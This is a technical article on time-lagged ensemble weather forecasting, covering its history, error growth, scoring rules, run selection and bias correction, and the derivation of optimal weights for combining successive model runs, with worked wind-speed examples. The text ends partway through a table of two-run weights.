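# Time-Lagged Ensembles: Building a Forecast Ensemble from Successive Runs of One Weather Model

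## What a time-lagged ensemble is and where the idea came from

A time-lagged ensemble is a set of weather forecasts from one model that start at different times and describe the same future moment. Weather centres produce such forecasts routinely. A model that starts afresh every six hours and runs several days ahead will forecast Thursday noon a dozen times or more before Thursday arrives. Normally each new forecast replaces the last, but a forecaster who keeps the older ones can average them, count how many predict a gale, or see how much they differ. This takes almost no extra computing, because the centre has already run the forecasts.

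Ross Hoffman and Eugenia Kalnay formulated the method in 1983 and called it lagged average forecasting. Kalnay (2004), in *Ensemble forecasting and data assimilation*, traces ensemble forecasting further back, to human forecasters who combined successive runs by judgement in the early days of computer forecasts.

### Runs, analyses and lead times

Every computer weather forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the present wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at each point of the model's grid. The grid has far more points than there are instruments, with wide gaps over the oceans, so the forecasting centre takes a short forecast from the previous cycle as a first guess and corrects it towards the new observations where it has them. The model then steps forward from the analysis, a few minutes of simulated time at a step, until it reaches the last day of the forecast. Each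 complete forecast is called a run. The centre repeats the cycle a few hours later with new observations.

A run's initial time is the time of its analysis. The valid time is the future moment that a forecast describes, and the lead time is the difference between the two. Users receive a forecast some hours after its initial time. *Forecast error of aggregated wind power* (2007), a report from the Danish laboratory Risø, put data collection at up to two hours and computing at about two more, so even the newest forecast could be based on data about four hours old. A lagged ensemble also includes earlier runs, which are based on even older data.

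Take one site where four runs forecast the wind for the same noon. The figures are invented.

| Initial time | Lag | Lead time at noon | Forecast wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight (newest run) | 0 h | 12 h | 11 m/s |
| 18:00 the day before | 6 h | 18 h | 12 m/s |
| 12:00 the day before | 12 h | 24 h | 9 m/s |
| 06:00 the day before | 18 h | 30 h | 8 m/s |

The newest run predicts 11 m/s. Looking at all four runs also reveals that the forecast rose by 3 m/s between the noon and 18:00 runs, and that the model still predicted 8 m/s when started from a state less than a day old. Whether this extra information is useful depends on why the runs differ.

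### Why small errors grow

Each run starts from a slightly wrong picture of the atmosphere, and the atmosphere amplifies the error. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, a memoir of ensemble forecasting at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the reason in a line of algebra. Write the state of the atmosphere as X and its rate of change as F(X). A small error δX then changes at the rate

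d(δX)/dt = J δX, where J = dF/dX.

The equations of motion are nonlinear, so J depends on X. The same small error may stay small for a week in one weather pattern and ruin the forecast within days in another. If F were linear, J would be the same in every weather pattern, and an error of a given size and shape would always grow at the same rate.

Edward Lorenz showed this in the 1960s with very small models, and estimated that the atmosphere loses all detailed predictability after about two weeks. Kalnay's course chapter *Ensemble forecasting* (2006) stresses that predictability varies from day to day. On some days the forecast holds for a week or longer, while on others it loses its skill after three days. Forecasts from equally plausible starting states eventually differ so much that only a probability makes sense. The chapter estimates that this takes roughly two or three days for the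 large-scale flow, but it can take only a few hours for an individual storm. Rainfall forecasts also diverge sooner than forecasts of the pressure pattern aloft.

Palmer thinks it is not enough to attach an error bar to a single forecast, even one that is wider on days when the forecast is less reliable. He cites the storm that struck southern England in October 1987 after a benign forecast. A set of forecasts, some of them with a violent storm, would have alerted people to the possibility of hurricane-force gusts, whereas a warning that the forecast might have a large error would not. Unlike a single forecast, a set of forecasts provides a measure of doubt that varies with the weather and a sample of what else might happen.

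### Mean, spread and scores

Call the members of an ensemble x₁ to xₘ. The ensemble mean is their average, x̄. The spread is their standard deviation around it:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (m − 1) ].

In the wind example, the mean is 10 m/s. The members differ from it by 1, 2, −1 and −2, the squares add up to 10, and the spread is √(10/3), or 1.83 m/s. Some authors divide by m instead of m − 1, which would give 1.58 m/s. With fifty members the difference would be negligible, but with four it matters which formula a study uses.

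The mean of several weather maps may not be a physically possible one. If two runs place the same deep low 500 kilometres apart, their average has a broad, shallow low with weaker winds than either run. Hoffman writes in *Evolving Topics in Data Assimilation* that the mean remains a realistic state while errors are small and grow linearly, but afterwards it is very likely not a solution of the governing equations.

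Forecasters judge a series of single-valued forecasts f against observations y, over T occasions, by the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[ (1/T) Σ(fₜ − yₜ)² ].

Squaring makes large misses count heavily, and it therefore rewards cautious forecasts, which will matter shortly.

Probabilities need other tests, such as reliability. Forecasts are reliable if events given a 30 per cent probability happen about 30 per cent of the time. In an unbiased, reliable ensemble of m interchangeable members, the average squared error of the mean also equals (1 + 1/m) times the average squared spread. For example, four such members with a spread of 1.83 m/s would have a typical error of 2.04 m/s in their mean. Lagged members are not interchangeable, because errors in the 06:00 run have had 18 more hours to grow than those in the midnight run. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*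 (2025) notes that this affects its own lagged ensembles, since a ratio of spread to error close to 1, the usual ideal, is harder to interpret when the members are not interchangeable.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability. If p is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

BS = (1/T) Σ(pₜ − oₜ)²,

with 0 for a perfect set of forecasts and 1 for the worst possible. Two of the four runs have the noon wind at 10 m/s or more, so a plain count gives that event a probability of one half. Suppose the instruments then record 9 m/s. The count scores 0.25 on this occasion. The newest run alone, read as a certainty, scores 1.

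The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same work for all thresholds at once. Let F(x) be the forecast probability of a wind of x or less, and let H(x) be 0 below the observed value and 1 from there upwards. Then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx,

which for an ensemble equals the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between pairs of members (each member's zero distance from itself included). With 9 m/s observed, the average distance to the observation is 1.5 and the second term is 0.875, so the CRPS is 0.625 m/s. For a single forecast the second term vanishes and the CRPS is just the absolute error: 2 m/s for the newest run. One noon proves nothing, of course, and had the wind been 11 m/s the newest run would have scored a perfect zero. Scores acquire meaning only over many cases.

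The ranked probability score falls between the Brier score and the CRPS and is used for forecasts with a handful of categories. Roulston and Smith (2003), in *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles*, calculate it by dividing the range of outcomes into bins and adding up the squared differences between each bin's forecast probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the bin contains what happened and 0 otherwise. They describe it as the Brier score for more than two outcomes. Most later writers use the name for a sum over cumulative probabilities, which penalises a forecast less for missing by one bin than for missing by five. The CRPS is the limit of this cumulative version as the bins shrink. All these scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

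### Epstein, Leith and the pull towards climate

In 1969 Edward Epstein made the first attempt to forecast uncertainty along with the weather, without using an ensemble. He wrote down an equation for how the whole probability distribution of the atmosphere's state changes over time. Solving it required too much computation even for a small model, so he kept only the means, variances and covariances and made an assumption about the third-order terms that these depend on. In a three-variable model by Lorenz, the approximation agreed well for several simulated days with the statistics of 500 separate forecasts.

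It did not scale to large models. A model with N variables has N means and N(N + 1)/2 variances and covariances, and according to *Ensemble forecasting*, stepping all of them forward takes about as much computing as (N + 3)/2 ordinary forecasts. For a model with a million variables, that is about half a million forecasts.

Cecil Leith proposed the practical alternative, Monte Carlo forecasting, in 1974. Forecasters add small random errors to the analysis, run the model from each altered state, and treat the results as a sample. Today's perturbed ensembles developed from this method. Leith also explained why the average of such a sample should be more accurate than a single run, and his explanation directly affects how to interpret the 1983 experiment.

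Measure the weather as a departure from the climatological average for the place and season, and let U be the variance of that departure. Someone who always forecasts the average makes errors with variance U. At a long lead time a single run has lost all connection with the truth, but it still contains weather of normal strength. Its own variance U adds to that of the real weather, and the error variance is 2U. An unskilful run is therefore twice as bad as no forecast. Now average m runs that have become unrelated to the truth and to one another. Their departures largely cancel, the variance of their mean is U/m, and the error variance becomes

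U(1 + 1/m).

That is 1.25U with four members and 1.125U with eight. Leith concluded that about eight members are enough for a good mean, though estimating the error itself may require more.

Averaging works partly by pulling the forecast toward the climatological mean as skill runs out. A forecaster can do that without an ensemble by multiplying a single run's departure from that mean by a factor a below 1. If the run has the right variance and its correlation with the truth is ρ, the best factor is a = ρ, and the error variance falls from 2(1 − ρ)U to (1 − ρ²)U. At ρ = 0.5 the raw run's error variance equals that of climatology, while the shrunken run's is a quarter lower. Hoffman and Kalnay would call such a forecast "tempered". If the usual noon wind at the example site is 7 m/s and ρ is 0.75, tempering turns the newest run's 11 m/s into 7 + 0.75 × 4 = 10 m/s, the same as the mean of all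 four runs. Beating the raw newest run is therefore not enough to show that an ensemble's older runs contain useful information.

### The experiment of 1983

Hoffman and Kalnay (1983), in *Lagged average forecasting, an alternative to Monte Carlo forecasting*, proposed getting Leith's sample from runs that a weather centre makes anyway. Their method combines the run that starts now with those that started one, two or more intervals ago, and averages them at their common valid time. In practice the interval is 6, 12 or 24 hours. Kalnay was Hoffman's postdoctoral adviser at NASA's Goddard centre in the early 1980s, and they used a toy model that Hoffman had developed for a thesis.

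Hoffman and Kalnay (1984), in *Lagged average forecasting, some operational considerations*, describe the same ensemble in a way that shows its similarity to Monte Carlo forecasting. Its starting states are the current analysis and the earlier forecasts that are valid now. In the wind example, the 18:00 run contains a six-hour forecast for midnight, the noon run a twelve-hour forecast and the 06:00 run an eighteen-hour one. These give three alternative midnight states alongside the midnight analysis, and letting the old runs continue is the same as starting new runs from those states. The perturbations are then the errors that the model has made over the past 18 hours, rather than random numbers as in Leith's method.

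To test the idea, Hoffman and Kalnay needed a "true" atmosphere that they knew completely. They used a simple model with two layers of air, a uniform effect of the Earth's rotation (the f-plane approximation) and only a few large waves. Uneven heating of the lower layer kept the weather going. A long run of one version, which solved the primitive equations, the fuller form of the equations of motion, served as the true atmosphere. The forecasts came from a quasi-geostrophic version, which assumes that winds stay close to a balance between pressure and rotation. Forecast errors could therefore come from the model as well as the starting state. Earlier studies had mostly assumed a perfect model by using the same one for truth and forecast.

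Hoffman and Kalnay "observed" nature every six hours, adding random errors. They ran many forecast experiments, spaced 50 days apart in the simulated weather, and compared the lagged average with a Monte Carlo average, the ordinary single forecast, and a baseline that blends persistence of the current weather with climatology. They also tempered the forecasts with a regression filter, as just described. For the lagged ensemble, the filter also weights each member according to the error expected in a run of its age.

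Both ensemble means beat the single forecast. Hoffman and Kalnay attributed this to averaging, which hedges the forecast towards the climate mean. Tempering then improved all three methods, and the tempered lagged average was the most skilful forecast they tested. This counts in favour of using the older runs, because the tempered single forecast was already hedged. But *Ensemble forecasting* reports that the lagged mean was only slightly better than the Monte Carlo mean.

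The lagged ensemble predicted forecast skill better than the Monte Carlo ensemble did. In these simulations the error of a single forecast grew slowly at first, then rose steeply, then levelled off. The steep rise came as early as day 5 in some cases and as late as day 20 in others. Hoffman and Kalnay tested whether the spread of the ensemble, which is known in advance, could predict when the error would pass half the climatological standard deviation. The correlation between the predicted and actual times was 0.68 for the Monte Carlo ensemble and 0.79 for the lagged one, so the Monte Carlo spread accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in timing and the lagged spread for about 62 per cent.

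Kalnay's chapter offers a likely reason. Unlike random perturbations, the error of a twelve-hour-old run is related to the weather of the day, because it has grown in the same flow that the forecast must now predict. It tends to be large where that flow is unstable. Kalnay calls such patterns "errors of the day". If they are small, the atmosphere has recently been easy to forecast and may well remain so for a while.

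It is unclear how far this result carries over to real forecasting. The test was fairer than earlier ones because it gave the model errors of its own, but two versions of one toy model are surely more alike than any model and the atmosphere. The random perturbations used for comparison were also a weak alternative. Palmer recalls that when Tony Hollingsworth of ECMWF added uncorrelated random noise to the starting state of a full weather model, the model's diffusion damped the noise before it could grow. Doing better than random perturbations implies little about how lagged ensembles compare with the carefully constructed perturbations that centres adopted later.

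The filter requires estimates of how large the errors are at each forecast age and how strongly errors at different ages are correlated. Hoffman and Kalnay worried that forecast centres change their models too often to collect a long, uniform record of either. Their 1984 note suggests describing these statistics with a few parameters and estimating only those. In a chapter written more than twenty years later, Kalnay knew of only one other study that had weighted the members by age, while the rest weighted every run equally.

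### First use in real forecasts

Forecasters soon adopted the method for routine use, starting with forecasts for the month ahead. In the early 1980s a branch of the British Met Office issued 30-day forecasts for ten districts of the United Kingdom to paying customers such as utility companies. The branch relied mainly on statistical relations with sea-surface temperature and current circulation patterns. Palmer, who joined in 1982, had to find out whether numerical models could help. A single run was useless at that range because two runs started 12 hours apart diverged radically within the month.

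Averaging lagged runs was the obvious remedy, but Palmer had a reservation that still applies. Averaging reduces the root-mean-square error by filtering out whatever is hard to predict, including the extreme events users most need to hear about. The branch's statistical forecasts were already probabilities, so Palmer's team expressed the model's output as probabilities too. From November 1985 they ran the model from seven consecutive analyses 12 hours apart, grouped the seven predicted circulation patterns by similarity, and derived probabilities from the groups. Palmer believes this was the world's first real-time probabilistic ensemble forecast from numerical models of the atmosphere.

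The oldest of the seven runs started three days before the newest. Palmer writes that, over a month-long forecast, the differences in skill between members were too small to be concerned about. In shorter forecasts, the members' age matters far more, and so does their number. Palmer argues that good probability estimates, especially for rare events, need 30 or more members, and that some of these would then start from analyses that were hopelessly out of date. With runs 12 hours apart, the oldest of 30 would have started more than two weeks before the newest. ECMWF therefore looked for ways to perturb a single analysis when it built an ensemble for the medium range.

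Long-range forecasts still use this method almost unchanged. *Coupled Ocean-Atmosphere Dynamics in a Machine Learning Earth System Model* (2024) starts a machine-learned model of the ocean and atmosphere every six hours during the first three days of each month, which gives a 12-member ensemble for a six-month forecast without anyone having to design perturbations.

### Two meanings of "poor man's ensemble"

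A time-lagged ensemble is also called a poor man's ensemble because it takes little computing to produce. In much of the literature, however, that term means a collection of single forecasts from different weather centres, each with its own model. Elizabeth Ebert used it this way in a 2001 study of rainfall forecasts. Roulston and Smith's glossary also defines it as forecasts generated by different models, and they report that the term is commonly used for combinations of several centres' operational forecasts.

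Wind-power forecasters used "poor man's ensemble" to mean successive runs of one model. Lars Landberg and colleagues put the phrase in the title of *Poor-man's ensemble forecasting for error estimation* (2002), a paper for the American Wind Energy Association's conference in Portland, Oregon. Both usages are reasonable, since somebody else has already paid for the forecasts either way, but results for one kind of ensemble do not transfer to the other. The terms "multi-centre ensemble" and "time-lagged ensemble" distinguish the two.

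The two kinds of ensemble can reveal different errors. Centres use different models and make their analyses differently, so a fault peculiar to one model shows up as disagreement with the others. The members of a time-lagged ensemble differ in age and starting state but share everything else. Suppose the model's hills around the example site are too smooth, which makes its winds there 1 m/s too strong. All four runs have this error, so their mean of 10 m/s is 1 m/s too high, but their spread is still 1.83 m/s, the same as it would be if the hills were right.

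## Choosing which runs to combine

A forecaster has to correct a shared bias like that 1 m/s separately, and also has to prepare runs of different ages before averaging them.

### Making the runs comparable

The easiest way to choose runs is to fix the valid time and work backwards. Centres file their forecasts by initial time and lead time, so each run supplies the chosen hour at a different lead time. *Time lagged ensemble of precipitation forecasts over the Eastern Mediterranean* (Khain, Levi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the Israel Meteorological Service. For the rain between 00 and 06 UTC on 21 November 2017, the ensemble used five runs that started 12 hours apart. When the period ended, the runs were 30, 42, 54, 66 and 78 hours into their forecasts.

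Rain accumulates over a period, so that period must start and end at the same times in every run. *Skilful probabilistic medium-range precipitation and temperature forecasts over Vietnam* explains that ECMWF's rainfall forecasts are totals from the start of the run. The six-hour amount in the newest of the five runs is therefore the total at 30 hours minus the total at 24, and in the oldest it is the total at 78 hours minus the total at 72. Subtraction cannot recover the peak gust or maximum temperature of a short period from the maximum since the start of the run, so the model has to output these for the period itself.

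Runs of one model normally share a grid, but the forecasting centre may have changed the resolution between runs, or may store later forecast days at lower resolution. In either case, moving all the runs to the coarser grid is safer, because interpolating to a finer one adds points without adding detail. For rain, averaging over each coarse grid box preserves the total amount of water, whereas taking the value at the nearest point may miss a shower or overstate it.

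Next comes bias, which usually changes during a forecast as the model drifts from the real climate towards its own. Let b(τ) be the average of forecast minus observation over many past forecasts with lead time τ. The corrected value for a run with lead time τ is then

x′ = x − b(τ).

Suppose the model's noon winds at the example site average 0.5 m/s too strong in 12-hour forecasts and 1 m/s too weak in 30-hour forecasts. Correcting these biases lowers the newest run's forecast from 11 to 10.5 m/s and raises the oldest run's from 8 to 9 m/s. Half of the original 3 m/s difference was drift, which would have looked like uncertainty about the weather without the correction.

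Trenary, DelSole and colleagues (2017), in *A new method for determining the optimal lagged ensemble*, subtract an average that depends on the starting calendar date as well as the lead time, because drift can vary with the season. This requires many past forecasts from the same model version, which ECMWF provides by rerunning its current model from dates in the previous 20 years. Without such an archive, the correction has to rely on fewer past forecasts. Alcott, Jankov and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated, probabilistic hazard forecasts from a Time-Lagged Ensemble*, used a fairly short training record to correct the rainfall in each of the three latest runs of the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), an hourly American model, before combining them.

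Finally, the newest run may not have reached the user yet. The Met Office documentation for its global ensemble gives a delay of 10 to 11 hours between a run's initial time and the release of its files. With four runs a day, the newest run available to a user is always at least 10 hours old and sometimes nearly 17.

### How many runs reach the valid time

Let L be the length of each run, h the interval between runs, and t the lead time of the newest run at the chosen valid time. A run that started k intervals earlier has a lead time of t + kh, and it reaches the valid time only if t + kh is no more than L. The possible values of k are the whole numbers from 0 up to (L − t)/h, so the number of runs is

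N = floor((L − t)/h) + 1,

where "floor" means rounding down. Runs of 48 hours every 6 hours give 5 members at 24 hours ahead, 3 at 36 hours and only 1 at 48.

Here t must be the lead time of the newest run that has arrived. Suppose it is noon, runs take four hours to arrive, and the user wants a forecast for noon tomorrow. The noon run is not yet available, so the newest is from 06:00. This makes t 30 hours instead of 24, and the count falls from 5 to 4. For an accumulation, t is the lead time at the end of the period, and the newest run must also have started before the period began.

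Studies that score past forecasts sometimes define the lead time differently. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* groups nine successive runs spanning four days and assigns the group the lead time of its middle run. A result for day 5 therefore uses runs with lead times of three to seven days. A forecaster working five days ahead does not yet have the newer half of these runs, so the result is comparable to that of a lagged ensemble whose newest run is three days from the valid time.

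The formula gives the number of runs available, which may be more than should be used. *Comparison of EPS51 with LAG6*, an ECMWF test described in a later section, used the six most recent. If each start produces several perturbed members, the total is the number of starts times the members per start. *Forecast Quality of Time-Lagged, Medium-Range, High-Resolution Ensembles over the United States* built lagged sets of up to 60 members from a ten-member system, for rainfall forecasts 60 to 84 hours ahead. The spread increased greatly from 10 members to 20, but grew more slowly beyond 20.

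### What an extra run adds

Runs that start close together make similar errors, because the first guess for each analysis comes from the previous cycle. Over a stretch of ocean without new observations, the analysis barely changes the first guess, so the midnight run starts from nearly the same state that the 18:00 run predicted for midnight, including its errors. The first guess also carries the influence of earlier observations into the midnight run. Runs that start several days apart have less in common, but the older run's errors have had longer to grow.

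Trenary and colleagues put both effects into one expression. Let C(τᵢ, τⱼ) be the average product of the errors of two runs with lead times τᵢ and τⱼ and the same valid time. For i = j this is the mean squared error of a single run. The mean squared error of the average of n runs is then

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ C(τᵢ, τⱼ),

with both sums going from 1 to n. A project report from NOAA (2023), the American National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, gives the same formula with the condition that the errors be stationary, meaning that their statistics do not change over time.

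Now assume that all n runs are unbiased and equally good, with error variance σ², and that every pair has the same error correlation r. The double sum contains n terms equal to σ² and n(n − 1) terms equal to rσ², so the error variance of the mean is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

Independent runs would give σ²/n. The n correlated runs are therefore worth

n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. Four runs with r = 0.8 are worth 4/3.4, or about 1.2. Their mean has a typical error only 8 per cent smaller than that of a single run. Further runs with the same correlation hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

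Fully independent errors are not a realistic goal, however, because even the errors of two members of an unbiased, reliable ensemble of interchangeable members have a correlation of 0.5. In such an ensemble, the observed value y behaves statistically like one more member. If all of these values have variance V and any two have covariance c, the errors x₁ − y and x₂ − y each have variance 2(V − c). Their covariance is V − c, because both contain y, so their correlation is 0.5. Leith's result for runs that have lost all skill is a special case, since putting r = 0.5 and σ² = 2U into the formula gives U(1 + 1/n). An error correlation well above 0.5 between equally good runs means that they resemble one another more than they resemble the truth.

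Such runs also have too little spread. The expected squared spread is σ²(1 − r), so at r = 0.8 the spread of four runs is about half the typical error of their mean. Alcott and colleagues found that HRRR runs from successive hours tended to underestimate the range of possible outcomes.

Equal skill is a strong assumption, and it becomes worse as the interval grows. Take just two runs, and let the older one's typical error be q times that of the newest. Their plain average beats the newest run only if

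q² + 2rq < 3.

The last column of the table gives the largest q that satisfies this condition.

| Error correlation r | Four runs are worth | Eight runs are worth | Upper limit | Largest useful q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | none | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

At r = 0.8, averaging the newest run with an older one whose typical error is 15 per cent larger gives a worse forecast than the newest run alone. Averaging helps only when the errors partly cancel, so an older run cannot help if its error is the newest run's error plus an additional, unrelated error. The average then keeps all of the first error and adds half of the second.

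To estimate r, a forecaster takes many past pairs of runs with the chosen spacing, removes the bias from each, and correlates their errors. Observation errors affect both calculated errors in a pair, which raises the estimate. This matters most at short lead times, when forecast errors are small.

Trenary and colleagues used the full covariances to find the best set of runs for forecasting the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves eastwards around the tropics over several weeks. They used past forecasts for the winters of 1999 to 2010 from CFSv2, an American coupled ocean–atmosphere model that was started every six hours and ran for 45 days. At lead times under a week, the newest run alone had the smallest error. Beyond a week, the best set combined runs started over a period of about five days, and starting the model more than four times a day brought little gain.

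These numbers should not be applied to thunderstorm forecasts, for which a five-day-old run is nearly useless. They also minimise squared error, and Trenary and colleagues warn that a different size might be best under a probability score. The method is more widely useful. Earlier work on seasonal forecasts had found the best size by brute force from a large archive, whereas Trenary and colleagues fitted a smooth formula with eight parameters to the error covariances of one run a day. The formula then predicted the errors of ensembles with four runs a day very well. It did less well when they kept only every fifth day's run, and its best ensemble for short lead times then included two days of starts, although the newest run alone was more accurate. The past runs used for such an estimate should therefore be spaced closely enough to capture how errors grow, even if the final ensemble uses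 fewer of them.

### Rain forecasts six hours apart

Rain from a high-resolution model is a harder test, because showers can form in different places from one run to the next. Mittermaier (2007), in *Using time-lag ensemble techniques to assess behaviour of high-resolution precipitation forecasts*, examined forecasts from the Met Office's 4-km model for May 2006. Runs started at 03, 09, 15 and 21 UTC and lasted 36 hours. The model simulated rain-bearing convection directly instead of using the usual approximate scheme, and used radar data to adjust its heating at the start of each run.

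Mittermaier divided the day into six-hour periods from midnight, so each began three hours after a run started. The newest run covered each period at lead times of 3 to 9 hours, and the four older runs covered it at 9 to 15, 15 to 21, 21 to 27 and 27 to 33 hours. These five members match the number the formula gives for L = 36, t = 9 and h = 6. Mittermaier calculated the mean, the maximum and the probability of rain from the five, and compared them with radar totals.

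On the afternoon of 10 May, the heavy showers in the different runs overlapped only slightly in location. The ensemble mean still showed the area at risk, with totals above 8 mm in six hours. The maximum of the five runs captured the largest totals better.

Over the month, the correlation between forecasts for the same period fell steadily as the gap between their starting times grew, but their skill against the radar decreased only slightly. Mittermaier concluded that successive runs were consistent overall but had enough spread to be worth combining. For high rainfall thresholds, skill did not always decline steadily with age over the 36 hours. Khain and colleagues likewise note that the latest available run is not always the best.

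The correlation in this study is between the forecasts, however, so it cannot be used as r. Two perfect rain forecasts would have a correlation of 1 but no errors. Correlating the errors would show more directly how much the older runs can contribute.

The combined forecast was good at separating wet occasions from dry ones. Mittermaier measured this with the area under the relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the probability required for a warning changes. An area of 0.5 means no ability to discriminate, and an area of 1 means perfect discrimination. The forecasts being compared had monthly mean areas that differed by only about 0.01, too little to favour one convincingly. Mittermaier suggested comparing them with a different measure, the discrimination distance. The probabilities were also biased and needed recalibration.

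One showery month is a small sample. The method does have the advantage of keeping small-scale features that averaging over neighbouring grid points would smooth away, and Mittermaier found that such smoothing could reduce skill for heavy rain. In *High-resolution time-lag ensemble PoP forecasts* (2007), Mittermaier proposed using the same five-run sets to help forecasters issue flash warnings with fewer misses and false alarms.

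### How a set of runs goes wrong

A model upgrade can fall in the middle of a lagged set. The National Weather Service (2021) scheduled version 16 of the American global model, the GFS, to begin with the 12 UTC run on or about 22 March 2021. For days afterwards, a set that included earlier runs mixed two versions. Suppose this had happened between the noon and 18:00 runs in the wind example, and that the new version blows 2 m/s too hard at the site while the old one was unbiased. The raw forecasts, from newest to oldest, are 11, 12, 9 and 8 m/s. Subtracting 2 m/s from the two newest gives 9, 10, 9 and 8. The mean drops from 10 to 9 m/s, the spread drops from 1.83 to 0.82, and the jump between the noon and 18:00 runs shrinks from 3 to 1 m/s.

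The sign of a model upgrade is a step between two particular starting times that appears in the same direction day after day, whatever the weather. It is safer to leave out the old runs until there are enough forecasts from the new version to estimate its bias. An upgrade can also change delivery times, and a late newest run increases t and may reduce the number of runs available to combine. The 2021 notice warned of delays to other models that take their starting data from the GFS.

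Runs of unequal length cause a different problem. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System* (2026) set 6 October 2026 as the starting date for a new regional model, the RRFS. A new run starts every hour, but according to a NOAA presentation, most runs extend only 18 hours, while those at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC extend 84 hours. Twelve hours ahead, the formula gives seven hourly runs. At 19 hours ahead, only the long runs remain, so the interval becomes six hours. At 06 UTC, a forecast for tomorrow evening can therefore include a run that has just started, but at 11 UTC its newest member is still the 06 UTC run, even if delivery takes no time. Errors that rise and fall with the hour of issue are a sign of this problem. The formula has to be applied separately to the short and long runs, without counting any run twice.

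Some cycles also start from better analyses than others. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* reports this for ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which many machine-learned models use as their starting state. The ERA5 states for 00 and 12 UTC use observations from up to nine hours after their nominal time, compared with three hours for 06 and 18 UTC, and forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC score better. In a six-hourly lagged set, every other member therefore has extra information, and error would zigzag with increasing lag instead of rising steadily. Using only the 00 and 12 UTC starts, or only the other two, removes the zigzag but halves the number of members.

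Even with identical cycles, the number of members falls as the lead time grows. If the 06:00 run in the wind example ended just before noon, the mean would rise from 10 to 10.7 m/s and the spread would fall from 1.83 to 1.53, although no forecast had changed. A chart of the coming days would show a kink each time a run ends. The shrinking ensemble also distorts comparisons between lead times, because some of the change in score comes from the change in ensemble size. In *Short-Range Numerical Weather Prediction Using Time-Lagged Ensembles*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2007) had eight members at one hour ahead, seven at two and six at three.

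One remedy is to use the same number of runs throughout and stop when the oldest one ends. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) does this with nine runs started 12 hours apart, analysing only complete sets, from day 2 to day 8. It also notes that a narrower window of starting times makes the members closer to interchangeable. A shrinking set may still be better for a forecaster who needs the longest possible range, provided the chart shows how many runs remain at each lead time.

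## Averaging the runs with equal or unequal weights

A plain average weights every run equally, although older runs are usually worse. In the wind example, the 06:00 run forecasts noon 30 hours ahead and the midnight run 12 hours ahead, yet each supplies a quarter of the mean. Giving newer runs more weight seems an obvious improvement. The right amount depends on the size of each run's errors and on how strongly the errors of different runs are correlated. When the correlation is high, the best weights can look very odd.

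### Deriving the best weights

If run i forecasts xᵢ and the observed value is y, the run's error is eᵢ = xᵢ − y. The weighted mean of the runs is Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of run i. If the forecaster has removed each run's bias, the weights should sum to one, because any other total brings a bias back. With weights that sum to 0.9, forecasts for a site where the noon wind averages 7 m/s would average 6.3 m/s.

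When the weights sum to one, the error of the weighted mean is simply Σ wᵢeᵢ. Its mean square is

Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢwₖRᵢₖ = wᵀRw,

where Rᵢₖ is the average product of the errors of runs i and k. These numbers form a square table R, the error covariance matrix, with the mean squared error of each run on its diagonal. The weights form the column w, and wᵀ is the same column written as a row. Equal weights of 1/n give the double sum that Trenary and colleagues used to choose the number of runs.

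DelSole, Trenary and Tippett (2017), in *The Weighted-Average Lagged Ensemble*, minimise this error with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for a minimum under a constraint. Let j be a column of ones, so that jᵀw is the sum of the weights. The quantity to minimise is then

wᵀRw − 2λ(jᵀw − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to the weights to zero gives Rw = λj, and hence w = λR⁻¹j. The weights sum to one only if λ = 1/(jᵀR⁻¹j), so the best weights are

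w = R⁻¹j / (jᵀR⁻¹j).

The multiplier λ is also the mean squared error of the best combination, because wᵀRw = λwᵀj = λ.

The condition Rw = λj means that, at the optimum, every run's error has the same covariance with the error of the weighted mean. Each entry of Rw is one of these covariances. If one run had a lower covariance than the rest, moving a little weight to it would reduce the error.

If the errors of different runs are uncorrelated, R has zeros everywhere off the diagonal, and the formula reduces to

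wᵢ ∝ 1/MSEᵢ.

If the runs' errors are uncorrelated, a run with twice the mean squared error of the newest run gets half its weight. All the weights are positive, and they fall steadily with age as long as the errors grow with lead time. However, successive runs of one model rarely have uncorrelated errors.

### Two runs

With two runs, the formula is short enough to work by hand. Let σ₁ be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the newest run, σ₂ that of the older run, and r their error correlation. The older run's best weight is

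w₂ = (σ₁² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

and the newest run gets the rest.

Suppose the typical errors are 1.0 m/s for the newest run and 1.2 m/s for the older one. At a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the denominator is 2.44 − 1.2 = 1.24. The older run gets a weight of 0.32 and the newest 0.68. The typical error of the weighted mean is 0.93 m/s, compared with 0.95 for equal weights and 1.00 for the newest run alone. Equal weights therefore provide most of the gain.

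At a correlation of 0.9, the numerator is negative, 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, and the denominator falls to 0.28, so the older run's best weight is −0.29. Equal weights now give an error of 1.07 m/s, which is larger than the newest run's error alone.

| Error correlation r | Weight of newest run | Weight of older run | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
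| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | −0.29 | 0.99 | 1.07 |

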